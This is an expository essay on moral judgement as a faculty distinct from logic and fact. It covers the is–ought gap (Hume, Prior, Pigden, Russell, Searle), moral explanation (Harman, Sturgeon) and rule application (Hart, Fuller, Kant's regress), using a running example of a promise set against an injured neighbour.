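# Judgement as a faculty distinct from logic and fact

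## The claim that some questions need judgement

Judgement, in the sense that matters to moral philosophy, is the ability to reach a conclusion that the facts and the rules of logic do not settle. People say that some doctors, magistrates, parents and heads of government have more of it than others. They usually mean something other than knowledge or cleverness, since a person may know a great deal, reason without error and still decide badly. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether this ability exists, what it consists of, and whether the conclusions people reach by it should count as true. The argument is sharpest in ethics, where informed and consistent people often disagree, but it also arises in law, medicine and science.

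### Two accepted ways of settling a question

Hardly anyone disputes that there are at least two good ways to settle a question, deduction and observation. In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If an interview starts at ten and the drive takes forty minutes, a driver who leaves after twenty past nine will be late, and anyone who accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion has made a mistake. Whether the car has enough petrol is an empirical question, meaning that observation or experiment can settle it, at least in principle. The driver settles it by looking at the gauge.

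The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, the last section of his first *Enquiry* (1748), held that there are only two kinds of inquiry. The first is demonstration, which deals with quantity and number and establishes results such as Pythagoras's theorem. A person who denies such a result, for example by claiming that the cube root of 64 is half of 10, has said something that nobody can distinctly conceive. The second kind concerns matters of fact and existence, where the opposite of a truth is always conceivable. It is false that Caesar never existed, but the thought contains no contradiction, so only experience can rule it out. Hume ended by saying that we should burn any book in a library that contains neither reasoning about number nor reasoning from experience.

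Hume's vocabulary can mislead a modern reader. By "moral reasoning" he means here reasoning about matters of fact, including history and astronomy, with no special connection to ethics. His "demonstration" is narrower than deduction, because he thinks that syllogisms outside mathematics merely unpack definitions. His example is that there can be no injustice where there is no property, which follows at once if one defines injustice as a violation of property. He gives ethics itself one short paragraph, where he assigns morals and criticism of the arts to "taste and sentiment" more than to the understanding. He adds that one can still investigate what people in general approve of, but that this is an inquiry into a fact about people. On this scheme, an ethical question is either a question about human feeling, which observation can answer, or not an object of inquiry at all.

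### A promise and an injured neighbour

Suppose you have promised to drive a friend to a job interview. As you are leaving, a neighbour comes to the door with a broken wrist and asks for a lift to hospital. Waiting three hours would be painful but would do no lasting harm. The hospital is in the opposite direction, and neither of them has another way to travel. Ruth thinks you ought to keep your promise, and Adam thinks you ought to take the neighbour.

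Many disputes like this end when somebody supplies a missing fact. If Adam believed that a delay would leave the neighbour without the use of the hand, a nurse could correct him, and he might come to agree with Ruth. But suppose that they already agree about the wrist, the friend's chances of getting the job, and how each of the two will feel if you let them down. Other disputes end when one party exposes a contradiction. If Adam had said last week that promises come before everything, Ruth could hold him to it. But he hasn't, and she has never said that the relief of pain comes first. Both accept that your promise counts in favour of driving the friend and that the pain counts in favour of driving the neighbour. The promise and the pain are both *considerations*, features of a case that count for or against a conclusion without deciding it. Ruth and Adam disagree about what the considerations,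 taken together, require.

"Fact" here refers only to descriptive matters, meaning how things are. Philosophers distinguish these from normative matters, meaning what is good or what ought to be done. Ruth and Adam agree on the descriptive claims. The example still works if, as some people believe, there are also moral facts, and Ruth and Adam disagree about one of them, namely what you ought to do. Neither of them can check that kind of fact the way one checks a petrol gauge.

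The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) gave a well-known earlier version of this case in *The Right and the Good*. He imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then had the chance to help the victims of an accident. He was sure that he would be justified in breaking the promise. He called keeping a promise and relieving distress prima facie duties, meaning that an act of either kind would be one's duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. He thought one should normally keep a promise, and break it only when the good to be done is very great and the promise comparatively trivial.

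Taken strictly, that formula favours Ruth, since a job interview is not trivial. But "very great" and "comparatively trivial" are matters of degree, so Adam can accept the formula and still insist that three hours of severe pain are bad enough, and one interview among several slight enough, to meet it. Ross wrote that when such duties conflict, one can only study the situation until one forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one of them is the more pressing. He argued that his opponents, who replace the list of duties with the single instruction to produce the most good, face the same difficulty, because they must still decide whether a given amount of knowledge is a greater good than a given amount of pleasure, and their answer too is only an opinion without a logical basis. Someone who applied their instruction to the wrist and the interview would have the same problem,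 because relief from pain and a better chance of employment have no common unit.

Facts still matter in questions that need judgement. Pianalto (2023), in *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties*, compares an easy conflict with a hard one. In both, you have promised to meet a friend for lunch. In the easy case, your mother has had an accident and needs to get to hospital, and almost nobody hesitates to take her. In the hard case, her car has broken down and she needs a lift to the food bank where she helps to serve lunch, and people are less sure. Pianalto thinks you should keep the promise, assuming the food bank can manage without her, but he would lean the other way if it could not open without her. So a change in the facts can change the verdict, and a person who ignored the change would be judging badly. The example of the wrist casts doubt only on whether all the facts together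 determine a single verdict.

### Berlin's third class of questions

Three decades after Ross, Isaiah Berlin described the difficulty in general terms in *The Purpose of Philosophy* (1962). He sorted questions by whether people know how to answer them. Someone who asks where his coat is knows to look in the cupboard, and someone who asks for the cube root of 729 knows to calculate. Berlin pictured one basket for empirical questions and another for formal ones, and described much of the history of thought as an effort to get every question into one or the other. Some questions fit neither, such as what time is, whether all men are truly brothers, and whether to choose liberty or equality when they conflict. He put these in an intermediate basket. Neither observation nor calculation answers them, and those who ask them "do not know where to look for the answers".

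Berlin granted that the division into two baskets was "drastically over-simple", since empirical and formal elements are hard to separate. He also thought that questions can move from philosophy to science. Astronomy was a branch of philosophy for as long as people reasoned about the heavens from notions of perfect bodies and their inner purposes, and it became a science when astronomers found ways to answer their questions through observation and mathematics. A sceptic can therefore predict that moral questions will move too. Berlin answered that the stock of such questions does not seem to get any smaller, but this is more an impression than an argument. The example of the wrist provides a stronger reply. Ruth and Adam already have the facts, so it is hard to see what further observation could contribute, unless it could show which of two considerations matters more.

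### The ability, and two classic definitions of it

The word "judgement" can mean a mental act, as when Ruth thinks a matter over and makes up her mind. It can also mean the statement that results, such as "You ought to keep your promise," or the ability to judge well, which Ruth has even when she is asleep and which one person may have more of than another. Dunn's *Kant on Moral Feeling and Practical Judgment* draws the same distinction in Immanuel Kant's work, between judging as an activity, the judgement that results, and the "power of judgment" that brings it about. The philosophical dispute is over the ability, since nobody doubts that people make up their minds and say what they have concluded.

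Aristotle gave the older of the two standard accounts in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He defined practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as, in Ross's translation, a "reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". He reached this definition partly by distinguishing practical wisdom from science and craft. Scientific knowledge, as he understood it, rests on demonstration and concerns what could not be otherwise. Nobody deliberates about such things, but people do deliberate about their actions, which could be otherwise. Craft aims at a product distinct from the making, while good action is its own end. A craftsman who errs on purpose is also better at his craft than one who cannot help it, but a person who acts badly on purpose is not wiser for it.

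Practically wise people grasp particular cases as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Aristotle thought that this grasp of particulars comes with experience, and he counted practical wisdom among the states by which the soul possesses truth. He used a separate, narrower term, which Ross translates as "judgement", for the ability to discern what is equitable. He remarked that we tend to credit the same people with practical wisdom and judgement.

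In "The Analytic of Principles", part of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant (1781) described understanding as the faculty of rules, and judgement as the faculty of telling whether something "does or does not stand under a given rule". A physician, a judge or a ruler may know the rules of his profession well enough to teach them and still misapply them, because he cannot tell whether they cover a particular case. More rules would not help, since he would need judgement to apply those too.

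In this passage, at least, Kant takes judgement to be applying a rule we already have. His definition would fit Ruth and Adam's dispute exactly if they had agreed that one may break a promise only in an emergency and were disputing whether a broken wrist is one, but they have agreed on no such rule. Kant himself would probably not have thought the case open, since on Ross's account he held that the duty to keep promises allows no exception for relieving distress. Even so strict a morality needs some judgement, as Dunn points out about lying, because a person who is certain that all lying is wrong may still not know how to avoid it. In 1790 Kant widened the notion of judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, he distinguished "determining" judgement, which places a case under a concept already in hand, from "reflecting" judgement, which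 starts from the case and looks for the concept. Reflecting judgement sounds closer to what Ruth and Adam are doing, but Kant developed it mainly for beauty and the study of nature. Aristotle's definition remains the better fit for the whole question of what to do, while Kant's describes one step in answering it.

### Three claims and two objections

People who say that a question "needs judgement" may be making any of three claims, and each can be true while the next is false.

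The *gap claim* is that the answers to some questions do not follow by logic from the facts. The *skill claim* is that people settle these questions with an ability they can use well or badly. The *knowledge claim* is that using this ability well yields true or justified answers.

The fact that some questions fall outside both logic and observation (the gap claim) does not show that any ability answers them (the skill claim). Someone could accept the gap claim alone and hold that Ruth and Adam might as well toss a coin. Berlin's essay supports the gap claim but gives the skill claim little help, because he said that in these matters there are no experts whose authority is beyond question. Some people could still be better at them than others, as good doctors are at medicine, without being beyond question. But his intermediate basket also holds puzzles about time and the existence of other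 minds, and few would expect a person of sound practical judgement to be especially good at those.

Someone could likewise accept the skill claim without the knowledge claim. One dress designer may have a better eye than another, by the standards of people who care about dress, even if there is no truth about dress to detect. The skill claim is partly empirical, since one can test whether some people reliably do better than others. But the test needs a standard for doing better, and the knowledge claim starts to matter in choosing that standard.

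Some critics say that judgement reduces to logic. They suggest that Ruth must hold some general principle about when a promise may be broken to prevent pain, even if she has never put it into words, and that her verdict follows by deduction from this principle and the facts. Adam's verdict follows in the same way from a different principle. These critics deny the gap claim, holding that there only appears to be a gap because some premises are left unstated. But if the principle is itself a normative claim that neither logic nor observation supplies, the gap has moved from the verdict to the principle.

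Others say that judgement is only taste. They can accept that logic and fact leave a gap, and even that judging is a skill, but they deny that it gives us knowledge. Hume's paragraph on morals is an early form of this view. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer later gave a harsher version, in which moral statements express feelings and are neither true nor false. Persistent disagreement does not establish this view. Bernard Williams, introducing Berlin's essays, warned that Berlin's reason for thinking questions of value contestable was not that they are "subjective". Berlin was interested in conflicts within a single mind, between goods that cannot all be had. When Ruth decides for the friend, she need not be expressing a fondness for promises. She may regard the neighbour's pain as a real loss and still think that she has the right answer.

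Defenders also differ in how strong a claim to knowledge they make. Ross thought we know, as certainly as we know anything, that a promise creates a moral claim on the person who makes it. But he thought we have only opinions about which duty prevails in a particular conflict. These conflicts are the cases in which people appeal to judgement, and the conclusions he defended there are justified but may be wrong.

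The two objections are hard to combine, because if logic settles the matter, taste has no part in it. A critic who wants to make both has to say that Ruth gets her principle from taste and then deduces the verdict from that principle.

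## Why facts and logic leave moral conclusions open

The claim that there is a gap between "is" and "ought" goes back to one paragraph by Hume, at the end of a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) in which he argues that people do not tell right from wrong by reason alone. He observes that moral writers begin by proving that God exists or describing human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence has an "ought" or an "ought not" in it. Readers hardly notice the change, he says, but it matters a great deal. Since "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he thinks a writer should explain it and give a reason for "what seems altogether inconceivable", namely how this relation can be deduced from others that are entirely different from it.

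Read literally, Hume's passage on "is" and "ought" is a request for an explanation and an expression of doubt. He does not prove that "ought" cannot be deduced from "is", and he does not say there that moral statements cannot be true. Most twentieth-century readers nevertheless took him to be stating a law of logic, which became known as Hume's Law, that a normative conclusion never follows by deduction from purely descriptive premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* also describes narrower readings. On one, Hume meant only that nobody can demonstrate a moral conclusion, and he left open whether facts could make one probable. On another, he was explaining how people first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice, which takes feeling as well as inference. Once they have those ideas, they can draw moral conclusions from facts about what human beings approve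 of, as Hume himself often does.

In *Hume on Is and Ought*, the philosopher Charles Pigden traces Hume's doubt to his logic teacher at Edinburgh, Colin Drummond, who taught that the conclusion of a valid syllogism only rearranges terms already in the premises. If that holds for all deduction, a conclusion cannot contain an "ought" that is absent from the premises. The agreed facts about the interview, the promise and the wrist contain no "ought", so neither Ruth's verdict nor Adam's could follow from them.

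### Prior's dilemma

Modern logic goes beyond syllogisms, and one of its simplest rules allows a conclusion to include content that is absent from the premises. From any statement A, one can infer "A or B", whatever B is, because "A or B" is true as long as one of its halves is. The New Zealand logician A. N. Prior defended Hume's Law in a 1949 book but used this rule against it in a 1960 paper. In his best-known example, the premise that tea-drinking is common in England implies that either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

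If that either-or statement is normative, a normative conclusion has followed from a descriptive premise, and Hume's Law is false. If it is descriptive, Prior can use it as a premise and add another descriptive premise, that tea-drinking is not common in England. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is clearly normative, so Hume's Law is again false. It does not matter that the added premise is untrue and the conclusion monstrous, since the law concerns only which conclusions follow from which premises.

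The dilemma rests on two assumptions, which Humberstone makes explicit in *A Farewell to Fragility*. The first is that at least some non-ethical statements have non-ethical negations, which is hard to doubt in the case of tea. The second is that every statement is either ethical or not. Humberstone does not allow a third class of mixed statements exempt from the law, though a defender of Hume might want one, because the point of the law is that nobody can deduce an ethical conclusion from premises that are all non-ethical, whatever other class they belong to.

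Even so, Prior's arguments look like a trick. From the fact that the neighbour has a broken wrist, it follows that either the neighbour has a broken wrist or you ought to drive your friend. Ruth cannot use this against Adam. To conclude from the either-or statement that he ought to drive his friend, she would have to show that the wrist is not broken, and then she would lose her only reason for believing the statement. Hume's defenders had to explain exactly what the trick is, and then prove a version of the law that Prior's arguments do not refute.

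### Two repairs

Pigden (1989) offers the first repair in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*. He points out that the fact about tea also entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, yet nobody would conclude that zoologists can deduce facts about hedgehogs from facts about tea. Both arguments remain valid if one replaces the new phrase with any other phrase of the same grammatical type. Pigden calls such a phrase vacuous relative to the inference. He then proves that any non-logical word that appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises must be vacuous in this sense.

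His proof works by reinterpreting words. Suppose a valid argument has "hedgehog" in its conclusion but not in its premises, and that replacing "hedgehog" with "poet" would make it invalid. Then the premises could be true while the conclusion about poets was false. If "hedgehog" is reinterpreted to mean poet, the premises stay true because they do not contain the word, but the original conclusion becomes false. A logically valid argument stays valid however its non-logical words are reinterpreted, so the original argument was not valid, which contradicts the assumption. It follows that facts alone entail a conclusion containing "ought" only if they would still entail it with "ought" replaced by something else, including its opposite.

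Pigden's argument works only if "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog" and not a logical word like "or". Many logicians treat it as a logical word and have built systems of deontic logic, in which "it ought to be that" obeys its own rules. One such rule is that whatever ought to be so is also permissible. Pigden replies that there is no deontic logic, because each proposed rule is false according to some serious morality. Martin Luther thought that God's foreknowledge makes every human act necessary and that God forbids some of those acts. He therefore believed in obligations that nobody could meet, and Pigden thinks logic alone cannot refute him.

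Gerhard Schurz's 1997 proof lets us keep deontic logic. As Pigden explains it, Schurz assumes only that the logic does not include a principle linking what is so to what ought to be so. Then, if an "ought" appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace whatever it governs and the argument stays valid. If the facts entailed a conclusion containing the claim that we ought to smite the godless, they would also entail a parallel conclusion in which we ought to smite the godly. So no argument of this kind can establish that anyone ought to do one thing rather than another. For Ruth, any valid deduction from the facts to "you ought to drive your friend" would work equally well for "you ought to leave your friend at home". The drawback is that Schurz has to list the normative words in advance, and sometimes the dispute is about whether a word such as "promise"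 belongs on the list.

### Russell's proof

Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, instead of a list. Each of her models has a set of worlds, one of which is the actual world. At least one world in the set counts as ideal, meaning that everything in it is as it ought to be. (Russell calls these worlds "superb".) The model also makes each basic sentence true or false at each world. "It ought to be that p" is true in the model if p is true at every ideal world, and "it is permissible that p" is true if p is true at some ideal world. "Necessarily p" is true if p is true at every world in the set.

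Changing only which worlds count as ideal produces what Russell calls an S-shift of the original model. A sentence is *normative*, in her sense, if it is true in some model and false in an S-shift of that model. It is *descriptive* if no S-shift can turn it from true to false. A simple model of the dispute between Ruth and Adam has one world in which you drive your friend and another in which you drive the neighbour, with the same promise and the same broken wrist in both.

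| Sentence | Ideal: the world where you drive your friend | Ideal: the world where you drive the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour has a broken wrist | true | true |
| You promised to drive your friend | true | true |
| You ought to drive your friend | true | false |

The general theorem is that descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion is true in every S-shift of every model in which the premises are true. To prove this, suppose that the exception does not apply. Then the premises are true in some model M, and the conclusion is false in some S-shift of M, called N. Because the premises are descriptive, the shift from M to N cannot make them false. The premises are therefore true in N while the conclusion is false, so the premises do not entail the conclusion.

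Prior's examples no longer refute the law. His either-or statement counts as normative, because in a model where the English do not drink tea its truth depends on which worlds are ideal. This is sensible, since the statement is equivalent to "If tea-drinking is not common in England, all New Zealanders ought to be shot", the kind of premise needed to draw a conclusion about who ought to be shot from a fact about tea-drinking. The inference from the fact about tea to the either-or statement is valid but falls under the exception, because when the tea half is true no shift can make the whole statement false. Prior's other inference uses the either-or statement as a premise. Since a shift can make that statement false, the premises are not all descriptive, and the law does not forbid the inference.

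Russell has a reason for the "unless" clause besides answering Prior. Many moral philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so if you are not able to do something, it is not the case that you ought to do it. George Mavrodes observed in 1964 that this principle seems to lead from a descriptive premise to a normative conclusion. For example, your friend's interview and the hospital are in opposite directions, so you cannot drive both people in time. It follows that it is not the case that you ought to drive both.

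Russell points out that closely related principles contain no denial, so the problem would remain even if the denial of an "ought" were not really normative. For example, if something is necessarily so, it is permissible for it to be so. She therefore accepts the inferences as valid and examines why they are special. If driving both is impossible, you don't do it in any possible world, including whichever worlds one picks as ideal, so no shift can make it true that you ought to.

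The same kind of exception arises outside morality. Adapting an example from David Lewis, Russell imagines two gods who know every truth that can be stated without words like "I" and "here". They know that one god throws thunderbolts and the other showers down manna, but neither can deduce which one he is. Yet if they know that all gods live on mountains, each can deduce "If I am a god, I live on a mountain." That conclusion is true no matter who says it, just as the conclusion about driving both is true no matter what is ideal.

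Facts can rule out some obligations by showing that nobody could fulfil them, but they do not settle which of the remaining options you ought to take. The facts in the dispute allow a world where you drive your friend and a world where you drive the neighbour. Shifting which of these worlds is ideal makes either Ruth's verdict or Adam's false without changing any agreed fact. If one accepts Russell's way of separating normative from descriptive sentences, this proves the gap claim for their case.

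### Barriers outside ethics

Pigden (2025) argues that the theorem gives no support to the idea that moral statements differ in kind from statements of fact and are perhaps neither true nor false, in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of the book in which Russell develops her proof. Russell also proves barriers of the same form between particular and universal claims, and between claims about the past and claims about the future. Suppose a model contains only two of the Cambridge spies, Burgess and Maclean, who both fled to Russia. In that model, all the Cambridge spies fled to Russia. Adding Blunt and Cairncross, who did not flee there, makes the universal claim false, while "Burgess fled to Russia" stays true. Similarly, changing what happens tomorrow can make a prediction false without changing any truth about yesterday.

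Nobody infers from the other barriers to entailment that universal claims lack truth values, or that statements about next week only express attitudes. The moral barrier exists for essentially the same reasons, so non-cognitivism needs some other argument. Past events do not entail future ones, but most people think past events can make future ones likely. Russell's theorem is about entailment, so it leaves open whether facts can support a moral conclusion without entailing it. Pigden does not draw out this consequence of the comparison in the review.

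Pigden also defends Hume's Law against an objection from supervenience, the thesis that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ descriptively. The objection is that if the descriptive facts fix the moral facts, a full statement of the descriptive facts must entail the moral ones. Pigden answers that even if a statement of the form "if the facts are like this, then you ought to do that" is necessarily true, it is not a truth of logic. Ruth and Adam can both accept supervenience, and so agree that the right answer is the same in every case exactly like this one, but still disagree about what that answer is.

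A more serious worry is about how Russell sorts sentences. In her models any set of possible worlds may count as ideal, which assumes that what ought to be can vary freely while the facts stay fixed. Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, objected to this assumption in two earlier proofs, one by Daniel Singer and one by Russell with Greg Restall. Some philosophers hold that the claim "one must not torture people merely for being inconvenient" is true by the meaning of its words. If they are right, the claim holds on every admissible choice of ideals, so no shift can make it false and the test classes it as descriptive. Woods and Maguire add that Singer's proof would work equally well for a gap between facts about the world and facts about a favourite octopus, so it shows something distinctive about ethics only if the sorting is right.

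The objection carries over to Russell's later proof, which allows the same freedom. She concedes in general that changing the logic changes which sentences fall on which side of a barrier, and that the resulting classification might be implausible, though the barrier itself survives. *Logic* still does not take anyone from the facts about the promise to Ruth's verdict. The meanings of the words might, in the way that the meaning of "bachelor" takes us from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife". Adding the premise that no bachelor has a wife turns the argument about Fritz into a deduction, and nobody needs judgement to accept that premise. If "promise" worked in the same way, nobody would need judgement to accept the bridge premise either.

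### An "ought" from a promise

In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), the American philosopher John Searle argued that a conclusion about what someone ought to do can be derived from facts. His derivation starts from words that one man, Jones, says to another, Smith, and each step has a linking premise that Searle considered factual or true by meaning.

| Step | Linking premise |
|---|---|
| Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." | None: an observer could hear this |
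| So Jones has promised to pay. | In normal conditions, saying this is promising, and conditions were normal |
| So Jones has taken on an obligation to pay. | To make a promise is to take on an obligation |
| So Jones has an obligation to pay. | Whoever takes on an obligation has it, other things being equal, and they are equal |
| So Jones ought to pay. | One ought to do what one has an obligation to do, other things being equal, and they are equal |

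Searle bases this on a general view about institutions. Some rules regulate an activity that people could carry on without them, but others, which he calls constitutive, make the activity what it is. Without the rules of chess there would be no such thing as check, and under those rules a player whose king is in check ought to get it out. Searle thinks promising works the same way, so that someone who thought a promise left the speaker as free as before would not understand what a promise is. *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics* (Butchard and D'Amico 2018) defends this part of his position and treats such constitutive connections as central to it.

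Searle's critics agree that his argument relies on a normative premise but disagree about where it enters. Sikora (1975) thought it entered at the start. He accepted that anyone who makes a promise has at least a prima facie obligation to keep it, but denied that facts alone can establish that someone has made one. *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'* (Thomson and Thomson 1969) attacked the last two steps. As Pigden reconstructs the objection, the problem is the phrase "other things being equal". To say that other things are equal is to say that nothing cancels Jones's promise and that no more pressing obligation overrides it, which sounds like a moral claim.

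Pigden thinks the Thomsons' objection blocks Searle's conclusion without defeating his argument. Searle could retreat to the conditional claim that Jones ought to pay if nothing cancels or overrides his promise. That is still a substantial moral claim.

A person can understand every word of the premise that a promise creates an obligation and still reject it. The English radical William Godwin did so in 1793. He argued that if what I have promised is just, I ought to do it because it is just, and if it is unjust, I ought not to do it, however solemnly I promised. Either way, he concluded, the promise adds nothing. Godwin knew what promises are and what their rules require, but he thought the rules did not bind him. The premise is therefore not true by meaning in the way that "No bachelor has a wife" is. R. M. Hare made much the same objection in 1964.

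Pigden illustrates the point with a duel. Lord Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting to bring in popery under a show of Protestant zeal, and Wellington challenged him. Following Searle's steps, one can argue that Wellington uttered certain words, so he issued a challenge, so he placed Winchilsea under an obligation to fight or apologise, so, other things being equal, Winchilsea ought to have done one or the other. Anyone who understands duelling will agree that the code required this, but few people now think it gave him a moral reason to risk being killed.

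Searle answered cases like this by holding that there is no obligation without some form of consent, and Winchilsea never agreed to be open to challenges. Pigden replies that people have often believed in obligations to which nobody consented. Orestes, for example, had a duty to avenge his father and a duty not to kill his mother, and he chose neither. Consent is therefore not part of the concept of obligation. If Pigden is right, the meaning of the words establishes only what Jones ought to do *according to the rules of promising*. To conclude that he morally ought to pay, one must add the bridge premise, which Godwin denied, that people morally ought to do what those rules require.

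Even if Searle is right and Godwin was confused, Ruth gains nothing, because the derivation shows only that, other things being equal, you ought to drive your friend. Adam has accepted that from the start. He thinks other things are not equal, because a neighbour is at the door in severe pain. They disagree only about whether that pain is enough to override the promise, and Searle assumes an answer in the last two steps of his derivation.

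A similar reply applies to Philippa Foot's *Moral Arguments* (1958). Hare had imagined a man who listens to everything his opponent can say and then rejects the moral conclusion anyway. Foot asked how he could, since nobody who had heard all the evidence that the earth is round would still ask for a reason to believe it. Her challenge has force against someone who claims that a broken wrist is no reason at all to help, but not against Ruth, who agrees that it is a reason and has an opposing one.

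### Whether observation could supply the bridge premise

G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the standard argument that, if the bridge premise does not come from the meanings of words, nobody could discover it the way chemists discovered what water is. Suppose someone proposes that to be good is to be pleasant. A person who knows that something is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "good" just meant "pleasant", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought the same would happen with any natural property, and concluded that goodness is a simple property outside the natural world that the sciences study.

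The usual reply is that an open question shows only a difference in meaning. Before experiments established the composition of water, someone could ask whether it was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen without misusing the word "water". "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance. Goodness might likewise be identical with some natural property, even if the words for them differ in meaning. Pigden accepts that Moore's argument shows "good" to have no natural synonym, but he agrees that it does not rule out this possibility. Discovering such an identity would not break Hume's Law, because the statement that goodness is the same thing as some natural property would itself be a bridge premise, which one could add to the facts to deduce moral conclusions.

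The comparison shows what is possible, but a discovery of this kind needs a method. Chemists could find out what water was because people agreed on samples of it, and because its composition explained how the samples behaved, including why an electric current splits water into two volumes of hydrogen for each volume of oxygen. People also agree on some samples of wrongdoing, such as gratuitous cruelty. But Ruth's view that a promise outweighs three hours of pain fits those samples, and so does Adam's view that it does not. The two views differ only over cases like the one in dispute. Deciding between them by the chemists' method would require an observation that one view explains better than the other.

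Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that moral claims do not explain observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of what she sees includes a proton, so her observation is evidence for the theory that there are protons. If you turn a corner and find some children setting fire to a cat for fun, you see at once that this is wrong. To explain your reaction, we need to mention the children, the cat, and your upbringing and moral outlook. According to Harman, we do not need to add that the act was wrong, since you would have reacted the same way whether it was or not. If so, your reaction is evidence about you, but not evidence that the act was wrong.

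Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that people often cite moral facts as explanations. Hitler, for example, did what he did partly because he was morally depraved, and if he had not been, he would not have done it and we would not believe that he was. Sturgeon also disputed Harman's claim about the cat. If the children's act had not been wrong, it would have been a different act. They might have been cremating a pet that was already dead, for instance, and you would not have reacted as you did. Harman's claim seems right only if we imagine the same cruelty and suppose that it is not wrong, which means supposing that our moral theory is mistaken. But if physicists were mistaken about protons, a physicist at the cloud chamber would still see a trail and think that a proton had made it. Sturgeon concluded that we rely on background theory in both cases, and that ethics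 is no worse off than physics.

This is a good answer to the charge that moral facts never explain anything, but it does not tell us how to obtain a bridge premise from observation. Sturgeon already uses one when he says that the act could not have been innocent without being different, because he assumes that burning a live cat for fun is wrong. Physicists also assume a theory when they use a cloud chamber, but rival theories of particles predict different trails, so physicists can test what they assumed. Ruth's and Adam's views do not predict different observations. Whichever of them is right about what you ought to do, the neighbour will be in pain for three hours if you drive your friend, and your friend will miss the interview if you drive the neighbour. Some moral claims may be easier to test, such as the claim that unjust governments provoke revolts, but a historian testing it would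 first have to decide which governments were unjust.

Ruth and Adam therefore both need a bridge premise, and philosophers dispute where one could come from. Searle and Foot looked to the meanings of words, and naturalists look to identities like that of water with H2O. Hare hoped to establish more than this from the logic of moral language, and Alan Gewirth from what anyone who acts at all must accept. People who believe in judgement think that we can see what the considerations require without deriving it from anything else. The premise need not be a general principle. Ruth could adopt the premise "Anyone in exactly this situation ought to keep the promise", and her verdict would follow validly from it and the facts. But Adam would have no more reason to accept this premise than he had to accept the verdict.

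## Deciding whether a rule covers a case

Suppose Ruth and Adam did agree that one may break a promise only in an emergency. They would have a bridge premise, but no verdict would follow until they had settled whether the broken wrist is an emergency. Adam would say it is, Ruth would disagree, and a closer look at the wrist would not help them. Kant's definition of judgement describes this step from an accepted rule to a particular case. The difficulty is easiest to see in law, where one person writes a rule and another has to apply it.

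### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that a general word such as "vehicle" must have a core of standard instances that nobody doubts, because otherwise people could not use it to communicate. He called the debatable cases around this core a penumbra. They resemble the standard instances in some ways and differ in others, and new inventions such as the electric scooter keep adding to them.

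If a toy car is a vehicle, it follows logically that the rule forbids it, but logic can't settle whether a toy car is a vehicle. Hart describes a judge who tries to avoid the question with a definition. The judge picks three features of an ordinary car (it normally travels on land, it can carry a person, and it propels itself) and counts as a vehicle whatever has all three. He must then ban a toy car if it has an electric motor, and allow bicycles and aeroplanes. Hart argues that this decision contains no more logic than an intelligent one would, although critics accuse such judges of an excess of logic. Picking the three features was a choice, and the judge made it without asking what the rule was for. Hart also cites a real case, *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court decided that a stolen aeroplane taken across state lines was not a "vehicle" under a federal statute.

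The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that a rule can be unclear even when a case falls within the core of a word's meaning. In his example, retold in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), a group of patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, but it is far from clear that the rule forbids the memorial. *Positivism and fidelity to law* (Fuller, 1958) concludes that we interpret a rule by looking for the aims of the whole provision, not by asking what single words normally refer to. If the council wanted to protect people on the paths from traffic, forbidding the memorial would not serve that aim.

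The truck shows that a thing can clearly fit a rule's wording without clearly falling under the rule. The rule still has clear cases. Nobody doubts that it forbids a motorist to drive across the lawn as a short cut, and Fuller can explain why, since there the wording and the aim both support the ban. Hart insisted that there can be no borderline cases without clear ones, and that if every case were open, it would make no sense to speak of rules controlling what courts decide. Appealing to a rule's aim also leaves some cases unclear. If the council wanted quiet, it is unclear whether the rule should cover electric cars. If it wanted a park that is pleasant to look at, the truck on its pedestal may conflict with that aim more than any other vehicle.

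### Kant's regress

A park keeper tired of these disputes might ask the council for a second rule defining what counts as a vehicle. Kant argued in 1781 that no such rule could remove the need for judgement.

1. To apply a rule to a case, a person must be able to tell whether the case falls under it.
2. Suppose she can tell this only by consulting a further rule, which specifies the cases that fall under the original one.
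3. The further rule is also a rule, so to use it she must be able to tell whether the case falls under it.
4. If she can do that only by consulting yet another rule, she will need another after that, and she will never reach the case.
5. But people do apply rules to cases.
6. So at some point a person must be able to tell that a case falls under a rule without consulting any other rule.

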